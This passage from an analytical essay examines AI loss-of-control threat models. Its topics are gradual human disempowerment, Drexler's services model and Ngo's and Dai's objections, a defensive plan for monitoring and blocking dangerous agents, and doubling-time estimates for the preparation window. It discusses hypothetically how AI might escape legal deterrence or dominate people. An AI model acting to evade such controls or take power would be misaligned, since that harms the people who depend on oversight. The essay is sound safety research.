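People might not notice disempowerment at first, because the economy could be growing fast. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, workers get 60. Output then grows to 1,000 units while labour's share falls to 6%, so workers still get 60. They can buy as much as before of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if automated firms bid up the price of land tenfold, the same pay buys only a tenth as much of the land people need to grow food.

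Governments would change too. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has good reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people. Even if elections continued, politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean.

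All of this could happen through bounded services. One writes a contract, another screens job applications and a third drafts a tax law, and each stops when it's done. Kulveit and colleagues say that getting individual AI systems to do what their designers intend isn't enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. This seriously weakens the case for treating the absence of a unified agent as a sign of safety.

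Unified agents could also appear during this period. Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that if a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It could then merge its systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

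*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment with three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The takeover scenario mainly involves domination. Gradual disempowerment could involve only the other two, which makes it harder to tell when it has begun or whom to resist.

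### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios ignore that people would notice and fight back. He finds that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in both slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

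Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on what they believe as well as on what the technology does. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could change events in the same way, long before AI has the abilities people fear. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

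Jedlička is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. Local opposition to American data centres is a small example of the feedback he has in mind. But resistance works partly because people are needed, and a strike does much less harm to an employer who can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, after which the future could go in several directions.

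People might instead rely on the law to protect them after their work has lost its value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that laws restrain a powerful AI only while it stands to lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what it can produce. A fine of £1 million deters a business that makes £2 million a year, but barely deters one that makes £2 billion. If laws still hold once people have no leverage, something else must be enforcing them, either another AI that cares about people or a constraint inside the AI itself. This argument applies less strongly to Drexler's model, because bounded services have no lasting interest in escaping the law. Their owners might, though, and the same limit on deterrence applies to them.

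The claim that the loss would be permanent also needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence over civilisation. But it counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have also permanently lost every realistic way to regain that influence, and it notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily cause that loss. For example, a country whose ministers can't write a budget without AI is dependent on it, but isn't permanently disempowered if voters can still replace the ministers and the new ones can change the system.

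The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Rentier states show that governments can neglect people they don't need, although people still run those governments. Labour's share of income stayed stable through every earlier wave of automation, so the argument depends on AI being able to replace people at nearly all cognitive work, which no earlier machine could.

### Can services build the defences first?

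Drexler's main reason for optimism is that he expected people to have superintelligent services before they faced a superintelligent agent. In the takeover scenario, they face the agent without comparable help. He expected the services to come first because AI should speed up ordinary research before it becomes dangerous. His claim that such services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents is partly a forecast and partly advice.

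People could then use the services to prepare. The plan that Drexler sketched has four parts:

- Teams use AI to design attacks and defences and test them against each other, in simulations biased in the attacker's favour.
- Defenders put the resulting security systems in place before any dangerous agent exists, with more resources than they are likely to need.
- They monitor untrusted actors closely enough to know the most physical damage each could do.
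- They block threats as they appear, using the mildest measures that work.

The plan relies on defenders having far more resources for analysis, intelligence-gathering and action than a dangerous agent. It doesn't require the agent to share human values or to be less intelligent than the systems guarding against it. Some defences can also be very hard to break, however clever the attacker is. Drexler noted that practical operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees already existed, though such a proof doesn't cover an employee who gives away a password.

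This is quite persuasive as engineering, but the politics are much harder, and Drexler deliberately set them aside. Countries often see each other's defensive systems as threats, a problem known as the security dilemma. Drexler wanted security services that were impartial and truly defensive, but governments would have to agree on who runs them. If a single leader ran the worldwide surveillance meant to defend against agents, it would concentrate power further.

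Ngo thought adequate global coordination was unlikely. He added that if services arrived and turned out not to be very dangerous, people would probably conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. That would make it hardest to persuade anyone to fund preparation during the quiet period, when defenders are supposed to be preparing.

Drexler called this period "unopposed preparation", but Dai objected that it may not exist if people can assemble an agent almost as soon as the services appear. The chance to take over the world before the defences are ready also gives people a reason to race, and that reason is stronger if the defences are expected to be better. The danger is greatest if the leading developer is racing.

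### How speed shortens the time to prepare

The time available for building defences depends on how far dangerous agents trail behind services, and on how fast AI is improving:

*time to prepare = number of doublings × time per doubling*

Suppose people can start serious work on defences once services reach a certain level, and dangerous agents become possible only after capability has doubled three more times. The number of months this leaves for that work depends on the doubling time. The best-known candidate comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019–2025, but only 89 days since 2024.

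Later estimates fall between these. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the METR measure that requires success 80% of the time. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that task length was doubling roughly every four months.

| Time per doubling | Time for three doublings |
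|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months |
| 4 months | 12 months |
| 89 days | Just under 9 months |

Task length is only a proxy for capability. A model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at protecting a power grid or attacking one. The measurements are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates for recent models downward by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The gap of three doublings is an assumption, and Dai objects that it might be close to zero.

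Faster progress doesn't reduce the defenders' advantage in capability. By the end of the gap, their services can handle tasks eight times as long as at the start, whether the gap lasts 21 months or nine. Speed therefore does little harm to defences that AI can produce largely by itself, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but much more to those that need factories, inspectors or treaties.

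A defence that needs six months of design, then 12 months of construction and negotiation, will be ready three months early if there are 21 months to prepare. With 12 months, it will be ready in time only if AI makes the design instantaneous and nothing else goes wrong. With just under nine months, it will be more than three months late even if the design is instantaneous. The doublings may also speed up during the gap if AI accelerates AI research. For example, three doublings that take four, three and two months take nine months in total, instead of the 12 they would take at four months each.

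Defenders could start before services reach the required level, but they would have weaker tools and a less obvious threat to point to. Drexler's plan for defence therefore works much better if progress is slow, although his model of recursive improvement applies at any speed of progress.

### Is it a model of the wrong stage?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo accepted much of the forecast. He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. A system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as a person does. If this happened in most professions, society could change enormously while AI was still not dangerous in the way the takeover scenario describes.

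He thought the model might describe the early steps towards AGI well but describe the later period, which worried him most, less well. He imagined a future in which services spread through every industry but never become good enough to do everything, while research on agents continues and eventually overtakes them. In that future, the superintelligent services that are supposed to provide the defences don't exist when the first dangerous agent appears, so there is no time to prepare, whatever the doubling time.

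Ngo expected this because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Shah replied that the services model was still better than picturing a vastly superintelligent agent let loose in the society of 2019. That is fair, since the world will have changed by the time such an agent could exist, but it could have many useful services and still be badly unprepared.

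They also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Ngo thought that technical research should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first, though he was less confident of this than of his other claims. He argued that agents were more likely to cause a catastrophe and that it's easier to make a difference to a large risk. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. Shah thought it reasonable to deal with services first if they arrived first, then use the services to prevent agents or control them from outside. When asked how likely the world was to get both services powerful enough for this and the necessary global coordination, he suggested about 5%, which he called a completely made-up number.
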